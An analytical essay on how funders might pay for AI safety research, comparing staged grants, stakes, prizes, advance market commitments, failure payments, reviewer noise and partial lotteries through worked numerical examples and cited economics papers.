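Suppose B's chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, and nobody knows which. If the funder pays the whole £500,000 at once, the expected gain is £50,000.

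The funder could instead pay £100,000 for a pilot and hold back the other £400,000. Including the cost of funds, the pilot costs £150,000 and the rest of the project £600,000. If the pilot reveals the true chance of success, there are two possible results:

- At 35%, the project is worth £1.4 million, so the funder continues and gains £800,000 on the second stage.
- At 5%, it is worth only £200,000, so the funder stops.

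The expected gain is half of £800,000, minus £150,000 for the pilot, or £250,000. That is five times the gain from paying everything at once. If the idea is bad, the funder has spent £100,000 on it instead of £500,000.

Pilots are rarely that informative. If a good idea passes 80% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, the expected gain falls to £110,000, which is still more than £50,000. But if everyone already knew the chance was 20%, a pilot that only tested this would be a waste of time. Staging is most useful for new ideas whose prospects are very uncertain.

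Other funders can also learn from a small first grant. Lach and colleagues cite Howell (2017), who found that seed grants from a US government programme significantly improved small technology companies' chances of raising venture capital.

### The next payment as a reward

Staging can also encourage effort, even in projects like C that will never earn revenue. Suppose the careful part of a pilot costs a team £40,000 and raises its chance of getting the second payment from 30% to 80%. The team will do the work if the second payment is worth at least £80,000 to it, whether or not it owns anything it can sell.

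The incentive ends at the last stage, which is usually the most expensive. A team that has received its final £400,000 has no further payment to lose, though it may still work hard because it wants the result or will apply for other grants later.

*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where a team may privately make a finding that improves its odds of success. Early in the research stage, the team has two reasons to work, since it might succeed directly or make a finding that it can profit from for many periods. Towards the end of the stage, the team has less time to profit from a finding, so the funder must offer a larger bonus for success. After the research stage, the funder keeps the team on only if it has made a finding, and then pays it until it succeeds.

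Other funders set a deadline, which, unlike a review, doesn't require them to judge unfinished research. *Funding the Real Deal* studies a funder who can't observe a team's effort or what that effort costs the team. The funder's best offer is a menu of contracts, each with its own initial payment, deadline and schedule of payments for a breakthrough.

But hidden effort makes pilots harder to interpret, because when a pilot finds nothing, the idea may be bad or the team may not have tried. Bergemann and Hege's *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning* studies this problem for start-ups whose value becomes clearer as investors spend money on them. It finds that keeping a team honest can cost so much that the investor ends the project too early. A safety funder in that position would give up on some ideas that deserved another year of funding.

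### Why a better project can get less after a bad review

Liu (2026), in *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review*, shows that a funder can do better by setting the terms in advance and letting each team choose among them than by waiting for the result of a review and then deciding how much to pay.

In the model, a funder pays for a project over two periods, with a review in between. The project's quality is fixed, and the team knows it and always wants more money. The funder wants to give better projects more money in each period, but can't charge the team or reward it for honesty. The review measures quality only roughly, though better projects are more likely to pass.

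In Liu's main example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and is also the chance of a good review. If a perfect project should get £1 million in each period, the best terms for two of the projects are:

| | Weaker project (quality ¼) | Stronger project (quality ¾) |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | £450,000 | £550,000 |
| Second payment after a good review | £750,000 | £650,000 |
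| Second payment after a bad review | £350,000 | £250,000 |

The stronger project gets more at the start but less afterwards, whichever way the review goes. This removes the weaker team's incentive to exaggerate. If it claims that its project is the stronger one, it gains £100,000 in the first period and loses £100,000 in the second, so it expects £900,000 in total whether it lies or not. The stronger team expects £1.1 million.

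Liu proves that some of this holds much more generally. Better projects always start with at least as much money as weaker ones, and they never get more than weaker ones after a bad review. After a good review, better projects can get more or less than weaker ones, although the very best tend to get less than those just below them.

The funder would find it hard to stick to these terms. Once a team has honestly said that its project is strong, a bad review is probably bad luck, and the funder will want to keep funding the project. If teams expect the funder to relent, they all have a reason to claim that their projects are strong. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the funder can commit to the terms in advance.

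The gain from such elaborate terms may also be small. A funder using simpler terms would give every project £500,000 at first, then £667,000 after a good review or £333,000 after a bad one. In a calculation based on Liu's example, using the review this way cuts the funder's loss from misjudged payments by 17% compared with having no review. Switching to the best terms cuts the remaining loss by only 4%. Most funders would probably do better to work on making the review more accurate.

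### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, its call for founders, in September 2026. The foundation's *About Project Tailwind* describes a shortage of "philanthropic founders", who would build things that markets won't provide. Coefficient Giving also pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of funding:

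| Stage | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop the idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch the organisation and expand it |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Not stated | Back an exceptional founding team or expand an organisation with a strong record |

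The largest seed grant is ten times the largest pre-seed grant and a hundred times the smallest, so Coefficient Giving can try many founders before making a large commitment to any of them. Applicants for pre-seed money don't need a legal entity. The foundation suggests that they spend some of the time talking to people already working on the problem, and accepts that they may decide to join an existing organisation instead, which would be a useful result from a small grant.

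The programme has no fixed midterm review. A team that is doing well can apply for seed money after three months instead of waiting for its first grant to run out. This saves time, but it also lets teams choose when the funder looks at their work, and they will apply when things are going well. A team that says nothing for a year may be struggling or may have a slow project.

The review is likely to be difficult. Coefficient Giving warns founders that nonprofits can't use revenue growth to judge whether their work is succeeding, and that avoiding a catastrophe is nearly impossible to measure. A pilot can show that a team can hire people and build a prototype, but in many cases it will provide much less evidence about whether the work makes AI safer, which is what a safety funder is paying for.

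Some funders reduce the guesswork by agreeing on targets at the start. DIV Fund's *What We Fund* describes grants that pay out as a team reaches milestones, and the UK's Challenge Fund also bases payments on milestone reports. Milestones are easier to set for building a tool than for theoretical work, where a good researcher may learn in the second month that the original plan was wrong.

Coefficient Giving sometimes starts with a large grant. It gave Resolution $160 million because it wants to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction. Its other recent large grants went to groups with a record. Coefficient Giving says its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch's renewal is more than double what it received over the previous four years.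 Giving a group more money after it has built a record is also a form of staging, even if no contract sets out the stages. For Resolution, Coefficient Giving had to rely on the founder's record instead of a pilot. A record is good evidence that someone can run a research group, but weaker evidence that a new line of research will work.

Coefficient Giving uses similar stages in global health. Its *Request for Proposals* for new funds offers grants of $200,000 to $10 million over up to two years, then $10 million or more over up to three. The foundation expects to make at least ten of the smaller grants and at least three of the larger ones.

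### What each extra stage costs

According to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, while complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. Tailwind promises faster decisions, and the foundation has shortened its investigations, but a second application still means more waiting.

Delay can cancel the benefit of a pilot. If B's tool would be useful for five years, and writing up the pilot and waiting for a decision takes six months, the tool loses a tenth of its value. With the imperfect pilot described earlier, the expected gain from staging then falls from £110,000 to £51,000, almost exactly what the funder would get by paying for everything at once. If the team could keep working during the review, most of that loss would disappear, but the funder would pay for a few months of work on projects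 that it then drops.

Delay matters more if powerful AI arrives soon. Coefficient Giving argues that money received today is worth more to an organisation than money arriving in two years, because hiring and planning take time. It uses this as a reason to give more now. The same reasoning supports funding projects in fewer stages.

Reviews also affect what researchers choose to study. B's team could show within three months that its tool catches known kinds of misuse on a small model. Testing whether the tool still works after users modify the model would take longer and might produce nothing to show. A team that needs another grant will be tempted to do the easier study. *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) cites Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), who found that long-term grants with a guarantee of freedom affect researchers' choices. Short grants with frequent reviews very likely affect them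 too.

The last drawback of funding in stages is job insecurity for staff. Someone hired on a nine-month grant has to start thinking about the next job after about six months, and a person with a family or a visa may not take the post. Tailwind encourages competitive salaries, which helps with recruitment, but the contracts are still short. Staff with insecure jobs also have a strong reason to make a failed pilot look like a success.

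A funder could deal with part of this by paying teams to stop. Suppose it offers £50,000 of wind-down pay to any team that reports its idea doesn't work. A team with a bad idea has a 30% chance of passing the review anyway. If another year of work is worth £100,000 to its staff, that chance is worth £30,000, so they would rather take the £50,000. The offer costs £37,500 on average, allowing for the cost of funds. If teams can tell from their own pilots whether their idea is good, the expected gain rises from £110,000 to about £212,000, before any cost of delay. However, the offer could attract people who already know their idea is bad and apply to get the pilot money and the £50,000.

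## Paying for research that earns no revenue

The loans described so far are repaid from sales, and project C, the theoretical result, has none. Lach and colleagues exclude such projects by assuming that *R* is above 1. The calculations below set *R* to zero, so they extend the loan model and are not results from the paper.

### The loan becomes a grant

The zero-liability contract lends almost the whole cost at an interest rate just below *R* − 1. When *R* is 0, that rate is −100%, so the team repays nothing and the loan is a full grant.

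A full grant covers the team's costs, so the team makes no profit whether the research succeeds or fails. A team with a 1% chance of success is therefore just as willing to accept the grant as C's team, which has a 20% chance, and the funder can no longer tell them apart by whether they accept.

Sorting returns if the funder keeps the small ε in the formula. The interest rate is *r* = *R* − 1 − ε, so with *R* = 0 the repayment per pound lent, 1 + *r*, is −ε. A negative repayment is a payment from the funder to the team. The team puts in a stake *b* at the start, and if the research succeeds it receives a success payment of

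*S* = (1 − *b*)ε = *b*σ/(1 + λ)

The team's expected profit is *pS* − *b*, which is zero at *p* = (1 + λ)/σ. For C, σ = 10 and λ = 0.5, so a team breaks even at *p* = 0.15. At that *p*, the expected benefit to the public is £750,000, which equals the full cost of a £500,000 grant.

With ε = 0.1, the stake is about £7,400 and the success payment about £49,300. C's team has a 20% chance of the payment, worth £9,900 on average, so it expects to make £2,500 and applies. A team with a 10% chance expects to lose £2,500 and stays away. This sorting loses little of the benefit, since funding C this way does about £249,000 of net good, compared with £250,000 for a full grant.

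C is easier to fund than B in one respect. No investor would back C at any *p*, so a generous offer can't lure its team away from an investor. An AI company or another foundation might still have paid for the work, and these terms don't address that possibility.

The terms also select only for *p*. Project E, the cheaper training method that would do more harm than good, has a 90% chance of success and would make £37,000 on average. The funder therefore has to turn down harmful projects before offering anyone a success payment.

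### Who can pay a stake

The stake is only 1.5% of C's budget, and few research budgets are accurate to within that margin. A team could add £7,400 to its estimated costs and recover the stake in the first month. To prevent this, the funder could ask the lead researchers to give up £7,400 of their own pay in return for the success payment if the research works.

Some funders already ask applicants to find money up front, though for a different reason. According to *How to apply*, the AI Security Institute's guide for Alignment Project applicants, the fund pays monthly in arrears, as the Challenge Fund does, and considers an advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. If C took a year, its team would have to cover about £42,000 before the first payment. That is far more than the stake, but it doesn't deter weak projects, because the team gets the money back even if the research fails.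 Paying in arrears does favour applicants with money in the bank. The fund is open to universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams, and a university can wait for payment much more easily than the others.

Lach and colleagues assume that teams are risk-neutral, but most people with modest savings would prefer a certain £10,000 to a one-in-five chance of £50,000. A common way to model this preference is to assume that a team values each doubling of its savings equally (logarithmic utility). The table shows how this assumption changes the decision to apply.

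| Team's savings | Lowest *p* at which it applies |
|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.29 |
| £100,000 | 0.18 |
| £1 million | 0.153 |
| Any amount, if risk-neutral | 0.15 |

C's team has a 20% chance of success and applies only if it has savings of about £59,000 or more. If it had only £20,000, the funder would have to raise the success payment to about £114,000 to attract it. A wealthy team would then apply even if its chance of success were as low as 6.5%.

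A smaller gamble deters fewer teams. With a stake of £1,000 and a success payment of £6,700, a team with £20,000 in savings would apply at a 17% chance of success. But hardly anyone would turn down a year's salary for fear of losing £1,000. The stake has to be large compared with what the team gains simply from being funded, and small compared with its savings. For a nonprofit that lives from one grant to the next, there may be no amount that meets both conditions.

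### Raising the stake until it becomes a prize

A £49,300 success payment also does little to encourage effort. Suppose C is like B, so that half the budget pays for careful work that raises the chance of success from 4% to 20%. The extra 16 percentage points are worth £7,900 to the team, but it could save £250,000 by skipping the work. The success payment would have to be at least £1.56 million for the team to gain as much from doing the work as from skipping it.

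The funder can offer that much and still keep weak teams out, as long as the stake rises in proportion. The success payment for C is always the stake divided by 0.15. If the stake reaches the full £500,000, the team pays for the whole project and the funder pays £3.33 million if it succeeds. This arrangement is a prize, which is at the opposite end of the same range of offers from a grant.

| Offer for C | Team pays first | Team receives on success | Team's expected profit | Net good, if the team works properly |
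|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grant | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | £250,000 |
| Small stake | £7,400 | £49,300 | £2,500 | £249,000 |
| Larger stake | £50,000 | £333,000 | £16,700 | £242,000 |
| Most of the cost | £312,500 | £2.08 million | £104,000 | £198,000 |
| Prize | £500,000 | £3.33 million | £167,000 | £167,000 |

If the funder can check that the team does the work, the offers at the top of the table are best because they leave the team with less of the funder's expensive money. If it can't check, only the last two offers are useful, because with a stake below £312,500, some weak teams would profit by taking the money and skipping the careful work.

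Very few academics can put up £312,500. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) explains that paying teams after they succeed makes them try harder but reduces the number who take part, and that the teams that can't afford to take part may have the best ideas. Start-ups and university laboratories also pay more to borrow than a government does, so a prize is an expensive way to buy research if they have to wait a long time for the money.

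A prize can attract too many teams as well as too few. Suppose several well-funded teams could attempt C independently, each with a 20% chance, and the funder picks the winner at random if more than one succeeds. Three teams would enter, because a fourth would expect to lose money. With two teams, the prize does £200,000 of net good. The third lowers this to £127,000, because it spends another £500,000 and much of its chance of winning comes from reducing the other two teams' chances. A funder making grants would have stopped at two. Clancy and colleagues add that having several teams helps less than it seems to if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

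### Who decides that a safety result has succeeded

An auditor can count a tool's sales, but somebody has to read C's result and judge whether it is what the funder wanted. That judgement decides whether the team gains £49,300 or the funder saves it. Clancy and colleagues warn that a funder can use a vague target as an excuse not to pay, and that researchers who foresee this will put in less work from the start.

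An honest judge also makes mistakes. Suppose the judge passes one failure in ten and rejects one success in ten. A team with a 6.25% chance of success then has a 15% chance of being paid, which is enough to break even. If the judge passed 15% of failures, even a team that was certain to fail would break even by applying.

The funder can correct for this if it knows how often its judge is wrong. Cutting the success payment to £33,600 moves the threshold back to 0.15. But C's team then expects to make only £1,300, and a team with a 10% chance expects to lose £1,300, so the terms separate the two teams half as well as before.

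The mistakes are also unlikely to be random. *AI safety prizes*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that entrants can learn what a panel of experts likes to hear and work on looking good. A precise technical target removes the need for a panel, but entrants will then look for ways to meet its wording without solving the problem.

The judge could also wait to see whether other researchers use the result. That would give the judge better evidence but delay the success payment. Ridley and colleagues use a discount rate of 10.5% a year for drug companies. If the team discounts future money at that rate and the payment comes five years late, £49,300 is worth about £29,900 at the start. The lowest *p* that makes applying worthwhile then rises to 0.25, and C's team drops out.

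Some of the best results of a grant would never trigger a success payment. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, helped the Future of Life Institute fund a set of AI safety projects. When it reviewed them a year and a half after they started, it still found it "somewhat difficult to assess" how well the grant had met its goals. The main goal was to help the field grow, and no single project's success or failure could determine that.

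### Prizes, purchase commitments and payment for past work

Clancy and colleagues distinguish absolute prizes, which go to whoever meets a target, from relative prizes, which go to the best entry. The Ansari XPRIZE was an absolute prize. It offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks, a target clear enough to leave little room for dispute. DARPA, the American defence research agency, offered a relative prize of $2 million for the fastest driverless car over a desert course. A relative prize only requires the funder to rank the entries, but the funder may end up paying for a poor entry because the others were worse.

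In an advance market commitment, the funder promises to top up the price of a product not yet invented, provided it meets a specification. Donors committed $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines. Frontier, launched in 2022, has committed $925 million to removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, according to *How to start an advance market commitment*. The funder can pay several suppliers, so a company that comes second doesn't lose everything.

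When the funder only tops up the price, buyers provide a second check, because they must want the product enough to pay part of the price themselves. This only works for research that produces something to sell, which rules out C's theorem. A monitoring tool like B would be a better candidate, since the funder could add to what each user pays.

Retroactive funding pays for work already done. The funder doesn't have to describe the result in advance, which suits a field where nobody knows what the next useful idea will look like, but it must judge how valuable the work turned out to be and who deserves the credit. A surprise payment can't have encouraged the work it rewards. It encourages later work only if researchers expect the funder to make more such payments and can guess what it will value. Researchers also have to support themselves until they are paid.

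| Instrument | What the funder settles in advance | What it checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute prize | The target | Whether an entry meets it |
| Relative prize | The topic and the rules | Which entry is best |
| Advance market commitment | The specification and the top-up | Whether the product qualifies and how many units people buy |
| Retroactive funding | At most, a promise to pay for good work | How valuable the work was and who did it |
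| Failure funding | The share of the cost it will repay | Whether the project failed and whether the team really tried |

*AI safety prizes* notes that competing for prizes also discourages researchers from sharing early results, failed attempts and useful tools, all of which matter in a small field. A funder could partly offset this by giving smaller prizes for intermediate results, on condition that the winners publish them.

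### Three questions about the work

Clancy and colleagues suggest choosing among these instruments by asking three questions:

1. Can the funder say what problem researchers should work on?
2. Can it specify what would count as a solution, in terms that somebody could verify?
3. Can it identify the most capable people before they start?

The framework is meant for governments, though Clancy works at Coefficient Giving. A funder that can't answer yes to any of the questions can only use broad measures, such as training researchers or giving tax credits. One that can specify a solution but doesn't know who will find it can use a prize or an advance market commitment. The paper gives AI safety as an example of a field where the answer to the second question is often no. A policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks but be unable to say what a verifiably safe one would look like.

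That is true of the field as a whole, but individual projects differ. The answers below are judgements about how the framework applies to three kinds of safety research.

| | A proof | An interpretability method | An evaluation suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the funder state the problem? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it specify success? | Yes, if it writes down the theorem first | Only for an artificial test | Partly |
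| Can it identify the best people? | Often not | Often, from their past work | Usually |
| What fits | Absolute prize | Research contract or a managed programme | Research contract, or a purchase |

A proof is the easiest of the three to pay for on success. If the funder states the theorem precisely, other mathematicians can check the proof, and software can check it too if the proof is in a formal language. The funder can therefore pay a solver it has never heard of. But a correct proof about a simplified model of an AI system may have little relevance to a real one, and checking the proof won't reveal that. The theorem might also be false, so the funder should offer the prize for a disproof as well.

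Interpretability is harder because researchers can give a convincing but wrong account of what goes on inside a model. A funder could plant a hidden behaviour in a model and pay the first team that finds it. This is probably a good contest, since the funder can easily verify the answer. But a method that finds planted flaws may miss the ones that arise in ordinary training, so the funder would be wise not to spend all its interpretability money on such contests.

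A funder paying for an evaluation suite can require a given number of tests, agreement among independent graders on the scores, and a check that the suite flags models with known faults. But the contract can't ensure that a model that passes will behave well in use. A suite could also meet every condition and still mostly measure capability, as many existing safety benchmarks do. Paying for delivery therefore makes sense, but a large bonus for meeting the specification would reward researchers whether or not the suite measures safety.

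The framework is less clear about ordinary project grants, which are the usual way to fund all three. Clancy and colleagues write in one passage that a funder can use project grants once it can state the problem precisely, but in their summary table, they allow these grants only when the answer to all three questions is yes. Under the table's stricter rule, the Alignment Project should have given much of its money to people or programmes instead of projects. The looser rule seems more sensible, since a funder can judge whether a plan is worth trying without being able to define success. Clancy and colleagues also treat the answers as matters of degree and the table as a starting point.

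### Paying when a project fails

Failure funding, the part-repayment that Ridley and colleagues propose for failed drug trials, depends on a market more than its name suggests.

In the model, a drug company knows its chance of success and the funder doesn't. The company can run a proper trial, or it can run a token one at a fraction of the cost, in which case the drug is certain to fail. The funder can pay before the trial, after a success, or after a failure. It should never promise to pay after both outcomes, because paying in advance has the same effect and companies prefer to get the money early.

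In the model, a funder wants to support drugs that would not be developed without help, so a company with a promising drug has a reason to understate its prospects. An advance payment of £100 is worth £100 to every company, but a payment of £100 on failure is worth £80 on average to a company with a 20% chance of success and £20 to one with an 80% chance. Paying on failure therefore sends most of the money to the companies that need it, and the others gain little by pretending they do.

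Two conditions keep companies from faking effort. The profit from a successful drug must be larger than the failure payment, so that the company still wants to succeed. The failure payment plus any advance must also be less than the cost of a token effort. In numerical tests, Ridley and colleagues find that a funder who rules out failure payments can do about 20% worse.

Neither the problem nor the solution applies to C. Since no investor would pay for C at any *p*, its team has nothing to gain by looking less promising than it is. Applicants for safety grants have much more reason to exaggerate their prospects. And because success earns no revenue, a failure payment favours the teams most likely to fail. If C's team paid the £500,000 itself, it would need a failure payment of £625,000 to break even on average. A team that was certain to fail would make £125,000 from the same offer, while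 one with a 90% chance of success would expect to lose £437,500.

Ridley and colleagues reach the same conclusion for drugs. They recommend failure payments only where a viable market exists, which rules out malaria. For a malaria drug whose trial costs $400 million, their best offer is $280 million in advance and about $2.1 billion if the drug succeeds.

The same formula gives an offer for C if the value of success is divided by the cost of funds and the team doesn't discount future money. If going through the motions costs 70% of the budget, as Lach and colleagues assume, the best offer is £350,000 in advance and about £452,000 on success. Only teams with a chance of success above 33% would accept, so C's team would not. The threshold is high because raising the success payment to attract weaker teams also means paying the stronger ones more. Unlike the government in Lach and colleagues'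 model, this funder doesn't count the teams' profits as a benefit. The formula also assumes that all chances of success from 0 to 1 are equally common. In a field where most projects are unlikely to succeed, the best offer would probably be aimed at weaker projects.

Older arguments for rewarding failure don't depend on a market. Ridley and colleagues cite work showing that such rewards can encourage people to report bad news and make researchers more willing to try risky ideas. The first argument supports wind-down pay for a team that abandons a bad idea. Such payments can be useful for safety research if they are small and the team gives something in return, such as a public account of what went wrong.

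### What safety funders have tried

There are few real examples of these instruments in AI safety. There seem to be no public records of safety research funded by success-repaid loans, advance market commitments or recoverable grants (which the recipient returns if the project makes money).

Small prizes for written work have the clearest history. Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano ran an early one and announced the results in *AI alignment prize winners and next round*. The contest received over 40 entries in two months. The organisers planned to give away $5,000 but were pleased enough to raise the total to $15,000. They divided it among six winners, then opened another round under the same rules.

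They called the prize a success, and it met their own expectations. But it provides little evidence about how to pay for research like C. The winners received $2,500 each on average, which may be a good reward for an essay but wouldn't cover a month of work by a small team. The number of entries also doesn't show how many would have been written without the prize.

There is even less evidence on retroactive funding. Alex Lintz requested "mostly retroactive funding" on the funding website Manifund for earlier work on how to communicate about AI safety, along with support for a career change. This is only a request, and the work wasn't technical, so it isn't evidence of whether the prospect of later payment leads anyone to do technical research.

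The Alignment Project came closer to offering a choice of funding instruments, because the UK government promised private investment as well as grants. There seems to be no public account yet of what those investors backed or how their investments turned out.

The lack of examples is only weak evidence that the instruments don't work, because funders have other reasons to avoid them. Clancy and colleagues note that agencies tend to keep using the instruments they have always used, and that until 2010 many American agencies had no legal authority to run prize competitions. Payment for success is also hard to defend until someone succeeds. A prize for a safety theorem could go unclaimed for ten years, leaving the funder with no grantees to visit or progress reports to show its donors.

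## Judging proposals with imperfect reviewers

Most safety funders ask reviewers to read the proposals and pick the best ones, rather than using contract terms to sort applicants. Sorting applicants by offering a loan repaid only if the project succeeds relies on what teams privately believe about their chances, whereas a review gives the funder an outside opinion. That opinion may be wrong, but reviews work even for projects without revenue.

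Suppose half the theory projects submitted to a funder are like C, with a 20% chance of success, and the other half would be just as valuable if they succeeded but have only a 5% chance. A £500,000 grant does £250,000 of net good if it goes to a stronger project and loses £500,000 if it goes to a weaker one. If reviewers approve 80% of the stronger projects and 30% of the weaker ones, the funder gains an average of £25,000 per application. But if weaker projects make up 60% of applications, the same reviewers lose the funder an average of £10,000 per application. The funder therefore has to consider both who applies and how accurate its reviewers are, and each affects the other.

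### Who finds it worth applying

A survey of American astronomers and psychologists found that lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on a grant proposal. If AI safety proposals took as long and succeeded at the Alignment Project's rate of one in thirteen, applicants would spend about 1,500 hours for every grant awarded.

Both examples come from Adda and Ottaviani, in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, who model how these costs interact with mistakes by reviewers. The model works as follows:

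1. Each team knows the merit of its own project, θ (theta).
2. Applying costs the team *c*, and winning is worth *v* to it.
3. Reviewers see a score equal to θ plus a random error, and the funder pays for every project above a pass mark.
4. A team applies if its chance of winning is at least *c*/*v*.
5. The pass mark settles at the level that exactly uses up the budget.

If an application costs £10,000 of a team's time and a grant is worth £50,000 to it, applying is worthwhile only if the team has at least a 20% chance of winning. Suppose 1,000 such teams could apply for 200 grants, and the merit of their projects is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The table shows what happens as reviewers' errors grow. All errors up to the stated size, in either direction, are equally likely.

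| Largest error | Teams that apply | Share that win | Average merit of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100% | 90 |
| 10 points | 264 | 76% | 89 |
| 20 points | 328 | 61% | 87 |
| 50 points | 463 | 43% | 81 |

With perfect reviewers, the best 200 teams apply and all of them win. Reviewing errors make strong teams less certain to win. This leaves money for others and lowers the pass mark until weaker teams also have a 20% chance. Adda and Ottaviani prove that, with a fixed budget, noisier reviewing always increases the number of applications.

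### When perfect reviewers drive everyone away

Some funders approve a fixed share of a field's applications instead of fixing the field's budget, as a teacher who grades on a curve gives top marks to a fixed share of the class. Under this funding rule, perfect reviewing is disastrous.

Suppose the funder pays for 30% of applications and reviewers make no mistakes. If all 1,000 teams applied, the bottom 700 would know they were going to lose, so they don't apply and save £10,000 each. With 300 applicants left, the funder pays for only 90, so another 210 teams drop out. The remaining 90 compete for 27 grants, and this continues until nobody applies, not even the team with the best project. Unlike the loan market, where trade breaks down because borrowers know more than lenders, this market breaks down because everyone has the same information.

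Random errors by reviewers keep teams applying. In the same example, 80 teams apply if errors can reach 20 points, and 200 apply if they can reach 50. The number of applications, and therefore the money, is proportional to the size of the errors. Under other assumptions about how merit is distributed, nobody applies even when reviewers make quite large errors.

Reviewer reliability matters most when several fields share a budget. If a funder divides the money in proportion to applications, the field with the less reliable reviewers attracts more applications and takes money from the others.

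### The European Research Council's reform

Adda and Ottaviani were able to test this using the European Research Council, which spends about €1.7 billion a year on research in every field. It sorts proposals into 25 panels within three broad groups. Until 2014 it gave about 39% of its budget to the life sciences, 44% to the physical sciences and engineering, and 17% to the social sciences and humanities. Within each group, it divided the money among panels in proportion to the applications they received. From 2015 it divided the whole budget this way, so a history panel that had competed for money only with other social science and humanities panels now competed with mathematics too.

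The reform changed each panel's competitors but not how well its reviewers agreed. If the model is right, panels with more disagreement than their new competitors should have gained applications and money.

Adda and Ottaviani couldn't get the council's own review scores, so they used 40,156 grades that reviewers had given to 9,964 proposals at the Research Council of Norway. They trained a language model to match each proposal to a European panel. Reviewers agreed most in mathematics and astronomy, and least in history and cultural studies. Adda and Ottaviani then compared how each panel's applications changed after the reform with how much noisier the panel was than its competitors.

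An increase of one standard deviation in a panel's noise raised its applications by 0.4 to 0.6 of a standard deviation, depending on how Adda and Ottaviani measured disagreement. The panel's share of the budget rose by a little over 0.4 of a standard deviation, which would take a typical panel from 4% of the budget to about 4.5%. After the reform, funding rose by 60% for the social sciences and humanities and fell by 20% for the life sciences.

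This is fairly good evidence that noise attracts applications, because the noisier panels were not already growing faster before the reform. But the evidence comes from a single reform, and Norwegian reviewers may disagree about different things from European ones. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error, because reviewers who share a blind spot will agree and still be wrong.

Growing budgets also attract more applicants. In 2009 an American stimulus law gave the National Institutes of Health an extra $8.97 billion for outside research. Where the agency invited new proposals, so many arrived that the success rate fell. It spent some of the money on proposals it had narrowly rejected, and these led to fewer high-impact papers than its regular grants did. Safety funders that expand quickly may well have the same experience.

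### Calls that mix theory and experiments

A safety funder may receive proposals for both theorems and experiments in the same call, as the Alignment Project did. Applying the model to such a call is an inference, and the result depends on which kind of proposal reviewers find harder to judge.

The Norwegian grades suggest that reviewers agree about mathematics. But a reviewer of project C also has to decide whether its theorem would matter for real AI systems, and safety researchers probably disagree most about that. An experiment that extends a familiar test may be easier to judge. A funder with a few hundred old reviews could check this by comparing how much reviewers' scores differed for each kind of proposal.

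If theory does turn out to be noisier, the funder shouldn't divide its money by number of applications. Adda and Ottaviani find that, when two fields are otherwise alike, the funder should move some money towards the one it can judge more accurately, because its grants there go to better projects. Dividing by applications moves money towards the other field, and gives reviewers in each field less reason to become more accurate.

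Judging all proposals in one panel creates a different problem, because sensible reviewers give middling scores to proposals they can't tell much about. Scores for theory therefore bunch in the middle, and few reach the top. Suppose a funder receives equal numbers of theory and experimental proposals, with the same spread of merit, and reviewers' best guesses capture 80% of the variation in merit for experiments but only 40% for theory. If the funder accepts the top fifth, about 60% of the grants go to experiments.

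The bias reverses if reviewers don't moderate their scores. Their larger errors on theory proposals then push more of those proposals to both extremes, and theory wins 60% of the grants. A funder would struggle to tell from the final list whether reviewers had moderated their scores.

Many teams can also present the same work as either theory or experiment. In a version of the model where applicants choose their field, strong candidates move to the field with more accurate reviewing, while weaker ones prefer the field with noisier reviewing, where their weaknesses are less likely to be noticed. The simplest precaution is to decide before the call opens how much funding each kind of research should get, and then compare proposals only with others of the same kind.

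### Drawing lots near the cut-off

Reviewers often can't say which of two proposals near the pass mark is better, so some funders now draw lots between them, a method called a partial lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council began in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019. Others, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, have also used partial lotteries. Panels spend less time arguing over small differences, and supporters hope that unusual ideas will have a better chance.

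*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proposes a method called MERIT for setting each proposal's odds of being funded. MERIT starts with a range of plausible scores for each proposal, such as the lowest to the highest that reviewers gave. It treats one proposal as better than another only if its range lies entirely above the other's, and treats their order as unknown if the ranges overlap. It then chooses the odds that select as many of the truly best proposals as possible, on average, under the least favourable ranking that the ranges allow.

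In the invented example below, the funder has two grants and six proposals.

| Proposal | Range of scores | Chance of a grant under MERIT |
|---|---|---|
| A solid experiment | 6 to 8 | 80% |
| Three unusual ideas | 4 to 9 each | 40% each |
| A weak proposal | 3 to 5 | 0% |
| Another weak proposal | 2 to 5 | 0% |

The solid experiment is certainly better than either weak proposal, so a weak proposal can be in the best two only if the experiment is too. The best two could also be any pair of the unusual ideas, so a funder that always picked the experiment and the same unusual idea might miss both. MERIT picks the experiment and one unusual idea four times in five, and two unusual ideas the rest of the time. Whatever the true ranking, the average number of the best two proposals it picks is at least 0.8.

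The Swiss rule draws a provisional funding line, funds proposals whose ranges are entirely above it, and draws lots among those whose ranges cross it. If the funder ranks the proposals by the middle of each range, this rule gives the experiment and the three unusual ideas a 50% chance each, which guarantees only 0.5 of the best two.

A method with a good guarantee doesn't necessarily give the best average result. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder with a full statistical model of its reviewers never needs a lottery, because it can fund the proposals with the highest expected value. MERIT is for funders that don't trust their scores enough to do this. When each proposal's range runs from its lowest score to its highest, an extra reviewer can widen the range but never narrow it, so more reviewing can make MERIT's outcome more random.

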